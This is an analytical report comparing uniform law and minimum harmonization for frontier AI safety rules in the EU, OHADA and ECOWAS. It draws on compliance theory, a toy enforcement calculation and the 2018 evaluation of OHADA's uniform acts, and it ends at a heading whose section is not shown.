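# Uniform law or minimum harmonization: which makes AI safety rules work across regional blocs?

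## What are uniform law and minimum harmonization?

A regional bloc is a group of states that makes common rules through shared institutions. It can make rules on a subject such as AI safety in two broad ways. Under uniform law, one text applies in every member state and no state may depart from it. Under minimum harmonization, the bloc sets a minimum standard that every state must meet and may exceed. Blocs have used both methods for decades in fields such as company law and data protection, so we can judge them by their record.

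The AI rules at issue concern frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. The rules apply to the companies that develop these models, and might require them to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, protect it from theft, or tell a public authority when something goes badly wrong. The EU's AI Act already imposes duties of this kind on developers of what it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

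### Three blocs

The European Union has 27 member states and the most developed institutions of the three blocs compared here. Its executive, the European Commission, can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to carry out EU law.

OHADA, the French acronym for the Organization for the Harmonization in Africa of Business Law, dates from 1993 and legislates only on business matters. *OHADA member states reopen talks on sustainable funding in Lomé* (Dossavi, 2026) counts 17 members and reports that OHADA's present funding, including their contributions, has been insufficient. Most of the founders were former French colonies. According to the law professor Dickerson (2016), in *The OHADA Common Court of Justice and Arbitration*, they hoped that foreign companies would invest more readily under laws that looked familiar.

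ECOWAS, the Economic Community of West African States, has a wider remit that covers trade, free movement and regional security. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger withdrew on 29 January 2025, according to ECOWAS's *Press Statement* (2025). Their withdrawal cut the membership from 15 to 12, as DW's *ECOWAS loses membership of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger* (2025) reported that day. All three countries remain in OHADA. Six others (Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Senegal and Togo) belong to both organizations, so the same ministries there handle texts from two quite different systems.

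### Sorting the instruments

The legal instruments of these blocs differ in whether a state may depart from the text, whether it must pass a national law before the rule takes effect, and who enforces the rule against the people and companies it covers.

OHADA's main instrument is the uniform act. Article 10 of OHADA's *Treaty on the Harmonization in Africa of Business Law* (2008) makes uniform acts directly applicable in every member state, regardless of earlier or later national legislation. National parliaments have no part in adopting them. The Council of Ministers adopts an act by unanimous vote of the states present and voting, the secretariat publishes it, and it becomes law ninety days later. The ministers adopted OHADA's *Uniform Act on Commercial Companies and Economic Interest Groupings* (2014) on 30 January 2014, and it entered into force only 95 days later, on 5 May. National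 courts hear disputes at first instance and on appeal. The final appeal goes to OHADA's own Common Court of Justice and Arbitration, which can decide the case itself instead of sending it back. Dickerson points out that the court thus works as the highest national court of each member state for OHADA law.

An EU regulation looks similar on paper. Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012) makes a regulation binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all member states. People can rely on it in national courts immediately (EUR-Lex, *European Union regulations*), though some member states have negotiated opt-outs from particular regulations. National authorities usually handle day-to-day enforcement.

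A directive binds each state to a result but lets national authorities choose the form and methods. Each state must therefore pass its own rules, a step known as transposition, generally within two years. EUR-Lex's *European Union directives* distinguishes two kinds. A minimum directive sets standards that a state may exceed, often because some members already have stricter ones. A maximum directive sets standards that a state may neither fall below nor exceed, so it aims at the same uniformity as a regulation but through 27 separate national laws.

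ECOWAS long relied on protocols, which are treaties that each state must ratify. According to ECOWAS's *45th Ordinary session of the Authority of Heads of State and Government*, lengthy ratification in national parliaments delayed these texts and paralyzed integration. In 2006 the bloc changed its system. Its heads of state now adopt supplementary acts, which add to the ECOWAS treaty and bind member states, while its ministers can pass regulations and directives much like the EU's. ECOWAS describes its regulations as directly applicable, but supplementary acts only as binding on member states and the bloc's institutions. A supplementary act may therefore still need a national law before it creates obligations for companies.

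The supplementary act on personal data (ECOWAS, 2010), for example, is a binding regional text that works largely like a directive. Its principles are detailed, covering consent, accuracy, security and the rights of the people whose data a company holds. But Article 2 requires each member state to establish a legal framework for protecting privacy, and Article 14 requires each to establish its own data protection authority.

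| Instrument | May a state depart from the text? | Must it pass a national law first? | Who enforces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHADA uniform act | No, unless the act gives states an option | No, except to set criminal penalties | National courts, with OHADA's common court as final court except on criminal penalties |
| EU regulation | No, unless the regulation or an opt-out allows it | Generally no | Usually national authorities and courts; the Commission for some rules |
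| EU maximum directive | No, in either direction | Yes | National authorities and courts; the Commission pursues states that fail to transpose |
| EU minimum directive | Yes, but only to go further | Yes | The same as for a maximum directive |
| ECOWAS protocol | Depends on the wording | Ratification, then usually national rules as well | Mostly national authorities |
| ECOWAS supplementary act | Depends on the wording | No ratification, but often a national law | Depends on the act |

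### Why the choice is several choices

An answer in one column of the table does not determine the answers in the others, so the table cannot be read as a scale from strict instruments at the top to loose ones at the bottom.

A uniform act is supposed to be the same everywhere, but OHADA's 2014 companies act deliberately lets member states depart from some of its directly applicable provisions. Article 10 of the French text, *Acte uniforme révisé relatif au droit des sociétés commerciales*, requires founders to have a company's articles drawn up by a notary, or in a form that offers equivalent guarantees, unless national provisions differ. Mondaq's *An introduction to business structures as contained in the revised Uniform Act* gives the minimum capital for a limited liability company as one million CFA francs, unless a member state's law stipulates otherwise.

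A minimum standard can also take effect without national legislation. The EU's 1996 wildlife trade regulation applies directly in every member state, but its legal basis is the environment chapter of the EU treaty, which allows any state to keep or introduce stricter protection. Even a directive can have some direct effect when a state has failed to transpose it into national law. For this, according to EUR-Lex, the directive's terms must be unconditional, clear and precise, and must give rights to individuals. A person can then rely on the directive against the state in a national court, but not against another private party.

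The type of instrument also doesn't determine who enforces it. ECOWAS's 2010 data protection act left enforcement to national authorities, while a 2008 supplementary act, listed in the *Official Journal Vol. 52 of the Economic Community of West African States* (2008), created a regional electricity regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, which is a regulation, the Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models and national authorities handle much of the rest.

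So even if each question had only two possible answers, a bloc would have eight designs to choose from. Strictly speaking, "uniform law" and "minimum harmonization" describe only whether states may depart from the text. But people tend to assume that uniform law also includes direct application and a strong court, and that minimum harmonization includes slow national legislation. This is understandable, since OHADA and the EU directive do combine the features that way. But when uniform law seems to outperform minimum harmonization, the reason may be direct applicability or the court, and a bloc could combine either of those with minimum harmonization.

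### Where compliance can fail

A rule has to pass through four stages before it changes what a company does, and it can fail at any of them.

The first step is adoption, in which the bloc's institutions must agree on a text. The unanimity requirement makes this hard, because any state can block a uniform act by voting against it. Dickerson cites OHADA's former head of legal affairs, who recalled that the Council of Ministers was frequently paralyzed because ministers feared criticism at home.

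The text must then enter national law. A uniform act or an EU regulation does so automatically. A directive does so when the state transposes it, and a protocol when the state ratifies it and passes whatever rules it calls for. Small drafting choices can affect when a text takes effect. OHADA member states are supposed to publish each uniform act in their own official journals, but under Article 9 of the treaty, a failure to do so does not delay the act. By contrast, Article 48 of the ECOWAS data protection act ties its entry into force to publication in the bloc's journal and in the gazette of each member state. Read literally, this means that one state's failure to publish could delay the act for every member.

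Authorities must also apply the rules by receiving and reading reports, asking questions and carrying out inspections. This takes state capacity, meaning staff, money, expertise and working courts. A regional text can order a state to create an authority but cannot provide its staff. The ECOWAS act seems to reflect this limit. Article 14 obliges each state to establish a data protection authority, but immediately afterwards it only encourages states without one to do so. Article 22 leaves the budget to the national government.

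The last stage is sanction, which can mean a penalty on a company that breaks the rule or a measure against a state that ignores its obligations. Under Article 5 of the OHADA treaty, a uniform act may create criminal offences, but the states undertake to determine the penalties. A company can thus commit an offence under a directly applicable act in a country whose parliament has never fixed a punishment for it. In the EU, the Commission can bring a state that ignores its obligations before the Court of Justice, and fines may follow. ECOWAS (2011) has a sanctions act that obliges member states to apply the bloc's protocols, supplementary acts, regulations, directives and court decisions.

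### One duty, three forms

A bloc might require developers to report a serious AI incident to the authority within fifteen days (an arbitrary number). A member state's obligations would depend heavily on the form in which the bloc writes the rule.

An OHADA uniform act would address the developer:

> A developer of a frontier AI model shall report every serious incident to the competent national authority within fifteen days of learning of it.

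AI safety is not on the treaty's list of business law subjects, so the ministers would first have to add it, which Article 2 allows them to do by unanimous decision. Once the act is in force, a member state does not need to enact the duty itself. It must still designate the authority and staff it with people who can understand the reports, and if the ministers have made it a crime not to report, the state must set the penalty. It may not keep a rule of its own. The act would override a national law with a ten-day limit, even though that limit is stricter. It would also override an identical national law, because the Common Court advised in 2001, at the request of Côte d'Ivoire, that uniform acts abrogate identical provisions as well as conflicting ones. A state that wants a ten-day limit would have to persuade the others to amend the act, again unanimously.

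A minimum directive would address the states:

> Member States shall ensure that developers of frontier AI models report every serious incident to a competent authority within fifteen days. Member States may set a shorter limit.

Each EU member must now pass its own rule before the transposition deadline and notify the Commission. It must choose a time limit for reports, and fifteen, ten or three days would all comply. It must also decide which authority receives the reports and what happens to a developer who sends none, at least where the directive leaves these points open. If the state does nothing, the Commission can sue it. Direct effect would probably help little in the meantime, because a duty to inform an authority does not obviously give individuals rights, and no private person could use the untransposed directive against the developer in any case. The developer does not have to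 report until the state acts.

An ECOWAS protocol would also address the states, but as parties to a treaty:

> Each Member State undertakes to adopt the laws needed to oblige developers of frontier AI models to report every serious incident to a national authority within fifteen days.

Here a member state must sign, ratify under its own constitution, pass the law, and then set up or designate the authority. When ECOWAS (2006) amended its treaty by protocol, the text took effect provisionally on signature and definitively only after nine states had ratified it. Signatories promised to begin implementing it in the meantime. Similar terms for AI incidents would put governments under some early obligation, but a developer in Ghana would not have to report incidents until Ghana had passed its law. If ECOWAS used a supplementary act instead, states would not need to ratify it, but each would still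 have to pass the law and set up or designate the authority.

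## Why might one model produce better compliance than the other?

Of the three drafts of the fifteen-day reporting duty, the uniform act would bind developers soonest, but they wouldn't necessarily report more incidents under it. Economists have long studied when a group of states should share one rule, and political scientists and lawyers have debated why states break rules they have agreed to. Most of this research is about taxes, pollution, trade or weapons, so we can only infer how its conclusions apply to AI safety.

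### The case for one text

The main argument for uniformity is that harm crosses borders. If a thief copies a frontier AI model from a data centre in one member state, people in all the others are exposed. The state that failed to prevent the theft bears only part of the damage, so it has too little reason to spend money on prevention. Alesina, Angeloni and Etro (2005), in *International Unions*, model this problem. In their model, each country pays for a public good, and every other member gets a fraction of the benefit, called a spillover. Countries that decide alone provide too little of the good. A union that sets one level for everybody can take the spillovers into account.

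States also compete for companies. A government can offer a lighter safety law to attract a developer, and a neighbouring state can respond with a lighter one still. A uniform law, from which no state may depart, prevents this. A minimum standard prevents states only from going below the minimum, so those with stricter rules can still relax them to that level. Under either model, states can compete through lax enforcement, for example by not hiring anyone to read the reports that developers must file. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, notes that when one member of an environmental agreement keeps violating it, the others may police their own industries less aggressively so that their firms do not lose out.

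Companies like a uniform law because they have to read it only once. Under a minimum directive, a developer that sells in all 27 EU states could face 27 deadlines and 27 forms. For frontier AI this saving is probably modest, because the developers are few and rich, and each could meet every deadline by adopting the shortest. Conflicting forms and definitions would be more of a nuisance.

### The case for a floor

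The economist Wallace Oates made the classic argument against uniformity in 1972. His decentralization theorem covers policies that affect only the people of the place that adopts them and that a central government cannot provide more cheaply. For such policies, letting each place choose its own level makes people at least as well off as imposing any single level everywhere. The case for uniform AI rules rests largely on the claim that one place's AI rules also affect people elsewhere.

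Compliance depends on a state's resources as well as its preferences. A poor state may value AI safety as much as a rich one and still think its next ten inspectors should go to banks or hospitals.

Alesina and colleagues model spillovers and differing preferences together. In what they call a rigid union, members vote on a single level, and the median country's preference wins. Countries whose preferences lie far from the median stay out, so uniformity shrinks the union and, with it, the spillovers. A floor, which they call a federal mandate, can enlarge the union because countries that want more protection can join and add to the minimum.

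But the floor is lower than the uniform rule would have been, because the median country expects to benefit from the extra protection that the keenest members provide, and so votes for less. Suppose, using made-up numbers in the three-country version of the model with logarithmic preferences, that each country gets a fifth of the benefit of whatever its neighbours provide, and that the keenest country values protection twice as much as the median one. Under a uniform rule, all three provide 1 unit. Under a floor, the required level drops to 0.64 and the keenest country adds 1.10. Total provision rises only from 3 units to 3.03, but the keenest country now supplies more than half of it and ends up slightly worse off than under the uniform rule. So strict states may not welcome a floor, even though it leaves them free to be strict.

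Two features of the model limit how well it applies to real blocs. Its members decide by majority vote, whereas OHADA's ministers must agree unanimously, so the most reluctant state can limit a uniform text to what it will accept. The model also assumes that every country provides what the rule requires, so it has no enforcement problem.

A floor also leaves room for experiment, an advantage the model omits. It is still unclear which tests best reveal a dangerous capability, or whether a three-day deadline produces more useful incident reports than a fifteen-day one. Under a floor, one state could try three days while the others watched the results. But states could test only stricter rules, so they could not find out whether a looser one would work just as well.

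### Why states break rules they have accepted

Whether a bloc should prefer a uniform law or minimum standards also depends on why states fail to comply. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally intend to keep their agreements, though they acknowledge that this can't be proved. They argue that most apparent breaches come from vague wording, a lack of means, or the time that large changes take.

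The point Chayes and Chayes make about means applies directly to AI. Any state, however poor, can obey a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere by not holding any. A treaty to cut sulphur dioxide is much harder to obey, because the government has to change what power stations and drivers do, and that takes legislation, technical judgment, staff and money. Frontier AI duties are more like the sulphur dioxide treaty. Even a simple reporting duty can be hard to meet. Chayes and Chayes note that four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully met the duty to report their annual consumption. Most of the states that had not reported were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.

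The remedies they favour are help, authoritative interpretation, and duties that start light and grow heavier as the parties gain experience. The ozone agreements developed this way. A 1985 convention imposed no substantive obligations, the 1987 protocol committed parties to halving consumption of the main chemicals by 2000, and by 1990 they had agreed to a complete phase-out.

On this account, uniform law has a clear advantage because it spares a short-staffed ministry the work of drafting a statute and steering it through parliament. A common court can also settle what the law means. The danger is that every national authority gets the same workload on the same day, however few people it employs. Either model can start with light duties and increase them over time, but under a uniform law, states that want stricter rules must wait for the bloc to amend it, whereas minimum harmonization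 lets them go further on their own.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, think this optimism rests on a biased sample. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears about as many mistakes in each, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearsed less may have chosen easier pieces. Similarly, states choose their treaties and avoid the ones they expect to break.

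These critics focus on the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Deeper agreements create a greater temptation to cheat, so they need a stronger threat of retaliation. In the critics' example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. To sustain a 5 percent cut, each has to threaten the other with two periods of retaliation. Even if both threaten to retaliate forever, the deepest cut they can sustain is about 37 percent.

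They also read the ozone story differently, citing economists who found that the Montreal Protocol largely codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Downs later reported a correlation of 0.74 between depth and the extent of enforcement across a set of environmental agreements. That fits the theory, but it doesn't show that enforcement caused the compliance, because states may build stronger enforcement into the treaties they care about.

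Downs accepts that some agreements need no enforcement, such as procedures for notifying other countries of nuclear accidents. Nobody gains by using a different procedure. A common form for AI incident reports would be similar, but making a company submit the form when the incident is embarrassing is an enforcement problem.

If this view is right, a high rate of compliance with a minimum directive may only mean that the minimum was low, and we can't compare the two models by their compliance rates unless we know how much each rule required. The models also differ in which states must change their law, since a minimum directive requires change only from states below the minimum, while a uniform rule requires it from every state whose law doesn't already match the text.

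*Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg, 2002) describes a case of almost exactly this kind in the EU. The EU modelled its air pollution directives on the German approach, so Germany had nothing to adjust. Spain's existing rules conflicted with the directives, and the Spanish authorities refused to implement them because upgrading the Spanish system would have been expensive.

Tallberg also found evidence that some states lacked the capacity to comply. In the 1980s, shortages of qualified administrative staff caused compliance problems in Belgium, Britain, Greece, Ireland and Italy. Yet Britain and Ireland faced fewer infringement proceedings (the Commission's formal cases against member states) than the average member, while France faced more, although staff shortages rarely caused problems there. He therefore considered capacity a secondary explanation, not the main one. I would not apply that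 ranking to West Africa, because Tallberg contrasts the gaps in EU states, which governments can fix once someone finds them, with the prolonged incapacity of many developing countries.

His larger claim is that the two schools' remedies complement each other, though the schools treat them as rivals. The EU first offers money and guidance, then monitors, then brings legal cases, and finally threatens fines. Before it could fine governments, they left a growing number of the Court's judgments unimplemented. After it gained that power in the 1990s, the cases settled included one against France in which the complaint was fifteen years old and the judgment eleven. If he is right, the form of a law matters less than the support and enforcement behind it, so a minimum directive with an active Commission should produce better compliance than a uniform act that nobody monitors.

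Neither school fully explains compliance in the EU, however. *Law and Order in the European Union*, a statistical study of violations between 1978 and 2002, reports that neither can explain the differences between member states, and points to how much autonomy governments have from their parliaments. This finding favours direct applicability, which removes parliaments from the process. Sedelmeier (2009) notes that both schools gave reason to expect serious compliance problems in the countries that joined in 2004, and calls their actual record puzzling.

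### When the weakest member sets everyone's safety

How much the other members should worry about one state that doesn't comply depends on how the harm spreads. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that a group's protection need not be the sum of its members' contributions. It equals the smallest contribution under a weakest-link rule and the largest under a best-shot rule. A low island where each resident builds a stretch of dike follows the weakest-link rule, because the sea comes in at the lowest stretch.

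Model theft looks like a weakest-link problem. If a developer keeps copies in three countries, a thief will go for the worst-guarded copy, and strong security elsewhere won't help. Releasing a dangerous model for anyone to download is similar, because one release from one lenient state makes it available everywhere. In both cases, a minimum standard protects the bloc only if it is high, because stricter rules in some states add nothing.

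Testing a model before release is closer to best-shot. If one capable authority finds a serious flaw and the developer fixes it in the version it sells everywhere, people in every member state benefit. Incident reports work the same way, provided the authority that receives them shares what it learns. A bloc therefore has good reason to let strict states go further on these duties. Oates's argument for local choice applies to harms that fall on local residents, such as when a city government's AI system wrongly rejects their benefit claims.

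Sorting duties in this way can help a bloc decide which ones to centralize. Alesina and colleagues found that when a union commits in advance to centralizing only the subjects with the strongest spillovers, it ends up at least as large as a union with an open-ended agenda, and most of its members prefer that arrangement. Protecting models from theft would be near the top of the list.

States have less reason to shirk when everyone's protection depends on the weakest link, because a state that skimps lowers its own protection too. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found in laboratory experiments that free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule, where only the largest contribution counts. So a weak link in AI security is perhaps more likely to lack resources than to be cheating,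 which is a reason to help it rather than punish it. But a government might accept a large shared risk in return for a large data centre, and the weakest link might lie outside the bloc.

### Law that nobody asked for

A state can have money and staff and still make little use of a law. *Economic Development, Legality and the Transplant Effect* (Pistor, Berkowitz and Richard, 2000) used data from 49 countries and found that how a country first received its law mattered more to how well its legal institutions worked than whether that law came from the English, French, German or Scandinavian family. Countries that adapted foreign law to local conditions, or whose people already knew its basic principles, did better than countries where neither was true, a pattern called the transplant effect. *Legal Origin Theory and the transplant effect*, a chapter in a book on law and development, argues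 that importing a law into a country that is not receptive to it and has no demand for it raises the cost of doing business and makes the legal system less effective.

The finding concerns whole legal systems, so we can't use it to predict how a single AI statute would fare. It does suggest a weakness in uniform law, and critics have long called OHADA's acts imported. Transposition at least gives national officials a chance to adapt a text to their own courts and procedures. They may not use that chance, and a ministry that copies a directive word for word has also imported it.

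Frontier AI rules may be an extreme case. In a member state with no frontier developer, few companies would need the law and few lawyers would learn it. Demand for it would most likely come from people harmed by an incident, and they may not know it exists.

### A toy calculation

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how these arguments conflict. Let protection equal the rule's strictness on paper multiplied by the probability that somebody enforces it. States A, B and C enforce the rule with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2.

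| Design | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule of strictness 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Floor of 0.5, with the states choosing 1, 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Uniform rule of strictness 1 that overloads C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Uniform rule of strictness 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Uniform rule of strictness 1, central enforcer | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Same floor and choices, central enforcer | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

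In the first two rows, the uniform rule does at least as well as the floor because it is at least as strict as anything the states choose for themselves and the probabilities stay the same. The floor can do better only if one of those assumptions fails.

The third row drops the assumption that the probabilities stay the same, because a heavier rule may overwhelm a small authority, which then does everything badly. The uniform rule is twice as strict as the floor in C, so the floor does better there only if the heavier rule cuts the probability of enforcement by more than half, from 0.2 to below 0.1. At 0.08, the floor does slightly better in C, but which rule does better overall depends on how the harm spreads. If the three states' protection adds up, the uniform rule still leads by 1.58 to 1.48. If overall protection is only as strong as that of the weakest state, the floor leads by 0.10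 to 0.08.

Now suppose the states can agree on a uniform text only at strictness 0.5, as they might if the vote had to be unanimous. The floor then does better in A and B, and C gets 0.10 either way.

The last two rows add a central enforcer that acts with probability 0.7 everywhere. Pooled national staff might achieve something similar. State C gets 0.35 under a minimum standard with central enforcement, but only 0.20 when it enforces the strict uniform rule itself. For the weakest state, who enforces the rule matters more than which rule it has. State A drops from 0.90 to 0.70 and would have reason to object unless it could keep enforcing as well. The 0.7 is also a generous assumption. A central body that acted with probability 0.3 would help C a little and make the other two worse off.

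### What the record can test

Good measures of compliance are scarce. Börzel (2001) argues that no data capture the actual level of non-compliance in EU member states, and that people often misread the Commission's statistics by ignoring changes in its enforcement strategy and growth in the number of laws and member states. Transposition dates, staff numbers, fines and court cases have to serve as proxies. The theories still predict different patterns in these records.

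If direct applicability improves compliance, uniform acts and EU regulations should become law on time even in the weakest states, while directives and ECOWAS texts should become law late and unevenly. Gaps in uniform law should appear wherever national governments must still act, such as in setting criminal penalties.

The Chayes view implies that enforcement depends on budgets and expertise. If a bloc replaces a directive with a regulation, as the EU did for data protection, differences in enforcement between national authorities should stay about as wide as before unless the weaker ones also get help.

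Downs and colleagues would expect breaches to cluster in the rules that governments find most burdensome, in rich states as well as poor ones. They would also expect compliance to improve when a bloc adds credible sanctions, even if authorities hire no new staff. Tallberg would expect courts or assistance alone to fall short.

OHADA offers a way to test the transplant effect. All 17 members have the same text, so if reception matters, courts and companies should use it most in the countries where lawyers already knew the law OHADA modelled it on.

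## Do OHADA's uniform acts take effect in every member state?

If direct applicability works as its supporters expect, a uniform act should become law on the same day in all 17 OHADA states, rich and poor, and problems should arise only where national governments still have something to do. One large evaluation followed four acts closely enough to test this. The prediction holds up fairly well, but some provisions in force everywhere were almost unused.

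### From the ministers' vote to the national courts

Because the OHADA treaty leaves national parliaments out, the organization needed another way to learn what each country would accept. National commissions formed for this purpose while OHADA was preparing its first acts, although the treaty does not provide for them. They sit in ministries of justice and bring in business lawyers, bankers and chambers of commerce. According to IFC and OHADA's *An Impact Assessment of OHADA Reforms* (2018), the chamber of commerce in Côte d'Ivoire got a clause removed from the insolvency act that would have required at least two creditors to start a case. Private equity funds have no seat on the commissions, and their managers complained that nobody had consulted them about the 2014 companies act.

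Once the ministers have unanimously adopted a uniform act, it takes effect automatically after a set period. OHADA published its revised insolvency act on 25 September 2015, and the act came into force exactly ninety days later in all 17 states. Under Article 10 of the treaty, it overrode conflicting national law from that day. A government cannot delay a uniform act by doing nothing, as it can with a directive.

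### What the 2018 evaluation measured

The evaluation covers the 2010 acts on commercial law and on collateral, the 2014 companies act and the 2015 insolvency act. Two consultancies, ECOPA and Economisti Associati, carried it out as independent evaluators, but staff of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's arm for private business, supervised them. IFC had supported the design of all four acts. The French government paid for both the programme and the evaluation, and IFC published the results jointly with OHADA's secretariat. These ties are reasons for caution about the favourable findings, although the evaluators are blunt about several failures, including some of the World Bank's own.

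The researchers conducted more than 150 interviews in Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Niger with officials, banks, businesses and lawyers, and collected data in six other member states. They also estimated the collateral act's effect on bank lending. Collateral is property that a lender can take if the borrower doesn't repay. The act let borrowers pledge more kinds of property and let lenders take some of it without first going to court.

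The evaluators used the synthetic control method to estimate what lending in Burkina Faso would have been without the act. They started with 122 countries outside OHADA and removed those that had made similar credit reforms or lacked data, which left 46. From these they built a "synthetic Burkina Faso", a weighted mix of countries chosen to resemble the real one in its lending and the make-up of its economy from 1995 to 2010, before the act took effect. If the two have very similar lending until 2010 and then diverge, the gap is the estimated effect of the act.

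The evaluators had enough data to try matching 15 member states with a mix of outside countries, and found an acceptable match for ten. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, they ran the same calculation on each of the 46 outside countries, which had no such reform. Burkina Faso's gap, relative to how well its mix had matched before 2011, was larger than any of theirs. A country would rank first among 47 by luck about 2 percent of the time.

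By this test, lending rose significantly in seven states. The evaluators estimated the additional credit between 2011 and 2015 at about $3.8 billion. Senegal accounted for $1.1 billion, Burkina Faso for $894 million, Togo for $729 million, Mali for $607 million and Cameroon for $417 million. The Central African Republic and Comoros had about $30 million each. Results were inconclusive in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire and Gabon. Côte d'Ivoire had just been through an armed conflict over its 2010 election, which the evaluators think may have hidden an effect.

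The $3.8 billion figure can count the same loan more than once, because bank credit is a stock of outstanding loans and the evaluators added up the gaps for all five years. A five-year loan from 2011 would count five times. Their figures for 2015 alone add up to about $1.2 billion, which is closer to what most people would mean by additional credit.

It is also less certain that the act caused the whole gap. In Togo the gap was already 6.3 percent of national income in 2011, although the act came into force only in May of that year, which is very fast for a change in collateral law. Burkina Faso, Mali, Senegal and Togo share a central bank, so a change in its policy could look like an effect of the act, though Benin and Côte d'Ivoire have the same central bank and showed no clear effect. The evaluators found no other major credit reform in the region during those years. But the result for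 the Central African Republic is much weaker when they leave Sierra Leone out of the comparison group.

The interviews suggest that the act had some effect. Banks in all three case-study countries routinely used a clause that transfers a mortgaged property to the lender without a court ruling if the borrower defaults. In Cameroon, a power company can build lines on public land under a government concession and pledge the concession to the banks that finance it. If the company defaults, the banks can transfer the concession to another operator. These deals are for large borrowers, and small businesses that rely on microcredit benefited much less.

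### What worked without governments, and what waited for them

Some provisions of the four acts took effect by themselves, while others needed a national law, money or software. This allows a comparison of rules that the same institution made for the same countries at about the same time.

| Provision | What it needed | Position by mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| New forms of collateral (2010) | Nothing from national governments | In force in all 17 states; banks used them in the three case-study countries |
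| Sworn declaration in place of a criminal record when registering a business (2010) | A change in office procedure | Introduced in all 17 states, but only partly applied in Cameroon and Niger |
| Simplified insolvency procedure for small firms (2015) | Nothing from national governments | In force in all 17 states, hardly used |
| Lower minimum capital for limited liability companies (2014) | A national law or decree, if the state wanted one | 13 states had acted |
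| Legal framework for insolvency administrators (2015) | A national law | Four states had acted |
| Special status for very small traders (2010) | National tax and social security rules | Almost no registrations outside Benin |
| Electronic company registers (2010) | Software, equipment, staff and laws on electronic signatures | Registers only on paper in 11 states |

The trader status, called *entreprenant*, failed. OHADA had taken the idea largely from France, where the equivalent status gave people simpler taxes and access to a strong social security system. A uniform act could copy the status, but each state had to provide the benefits. Of the nine countries the evaluators visited, eight had no registered *entreprenants*, and the Democratic Republic of Congo had registered 12 in four years. Benin had 341 by April 2016, after a costly campaign of personal visits, business training and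 help with taxes. An earlier World Bank study there found that firms gained little from the status in their first two years.

National inaction was only part of the problem. Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Niger already had simpler arrangements for small businesses that people understood. In Cameroon, registrations under the older form kept rising while nobody took up the new one.

The register project failed for more practical reasons. OHADA wanted every state to computerize its company and collateral registers and send copies of the data to the common court in Abidjan. OHADA received its standard software only in 2016. By then Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal had built their own systems, and Cameroon was still running 120 separate registers on paper. OHADA had its software installed on a server at Abidjan's commercial court, but the court never used it because moving its files would have taken a lot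 of work for no clear benefit. The World Bank had paid for the court's system through a national project and was paying for OHADA's competing one through a regional project.

States can act quickly on provisions that require national action, as the minimum capital rule shows. The 2014 companies act let states drop the requirement that founders put up one million CFA francs (about €1,500). Eight states did so before the end of that year, including Benin, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal, which acted before the act was in force. Five more followed by March 2017, and the Central African Republic in November of that year. The change needed only a short legal text, cost the government little and pleased local businesses. In Senegal, about 700 more limited liability companies registered each year than expected from the earlier trend, although lawyers in Niger warned that many new companies there would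 soon fail.

Direct applicability also does not guarantee that anyone uses a rule. Niger had no small-business case under the simplified insolvency procedure by June 2017, and Abidjan's commercial court had none in 2015. Business people in Cameroon and Niger told the evaluators that insolvency proceedings still carried a stigma. The act was also only 18 months old in June 2017.

Officials can also weaken a directly applicable rule. The sworn declaration was meant to let founders register without first travelling to their place of birth for a criminal record, which they could supply within 75 days. In Cameroon this worked at the one-stop business centres, but founders who went straight to the register reportedly still had to produce the record at once. Niger offered the option only to people born outside the capital. But neither Niger nor Côte d'Ivoire penalized founders who never supplied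 the record, so some may have avoided the check.

The evaluators conclude that OHADA, an organization of lawyers, succeeds when it sticks to business law, and they think it went wrong when it moved into taxes and information technology. That explanation fits the table about as well as direct applicability does. The two are hard to separate because business law is also where a text can take effect with little further action.

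The collateral act also did well because banks wanted to use it. They could write the new clauses into their contracts and enforce them in their own interest, so no inspector had to check compliance. A duty to report AI incidents, by contrast, would need an authority to pursue developers who stay silent. That makes the duty more like the company registers than the collateral rules, even though its text would apply directly from the first day.

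### Rules that a uniform act cannot reach

Even where a uniform act is fully in force, companies are also subject to rules that OHADA does not control. The collateral act ended the need to register a pledge with the tax office, but tax is outside OHADA's powers, and most states kept collecting the registration charge. The World Bank's Doing Business report on the OHADA countries also found that the rules entrepreneurs face still vary depending on where they set up.

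Central banks were a more serious obstacle. They decide how much capital a commercial bank must hold against its loans, and good collateral can reduce that amount. The West African central bank had not updated its rules since 2000, so the new forms of collateral did not lower banks' capital requirements. Banks could lawfully accept them but had less reason to. OHADA had no regular channel for settling such questions with the region's two central banks, and the national commissions in Niger and Côte d'Ivoire had to raise the matter with the West African central bank's local offices.

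OHADA's uniform acts override national law, but that does not settle which text prevails when another regional body has rules on the same subject. An OHADA act on AI would probably face this problem wherever such rules already exist. For example, six OHADA states are also bound by ECOWAS's rules on personal data.

### Evidence since 2018

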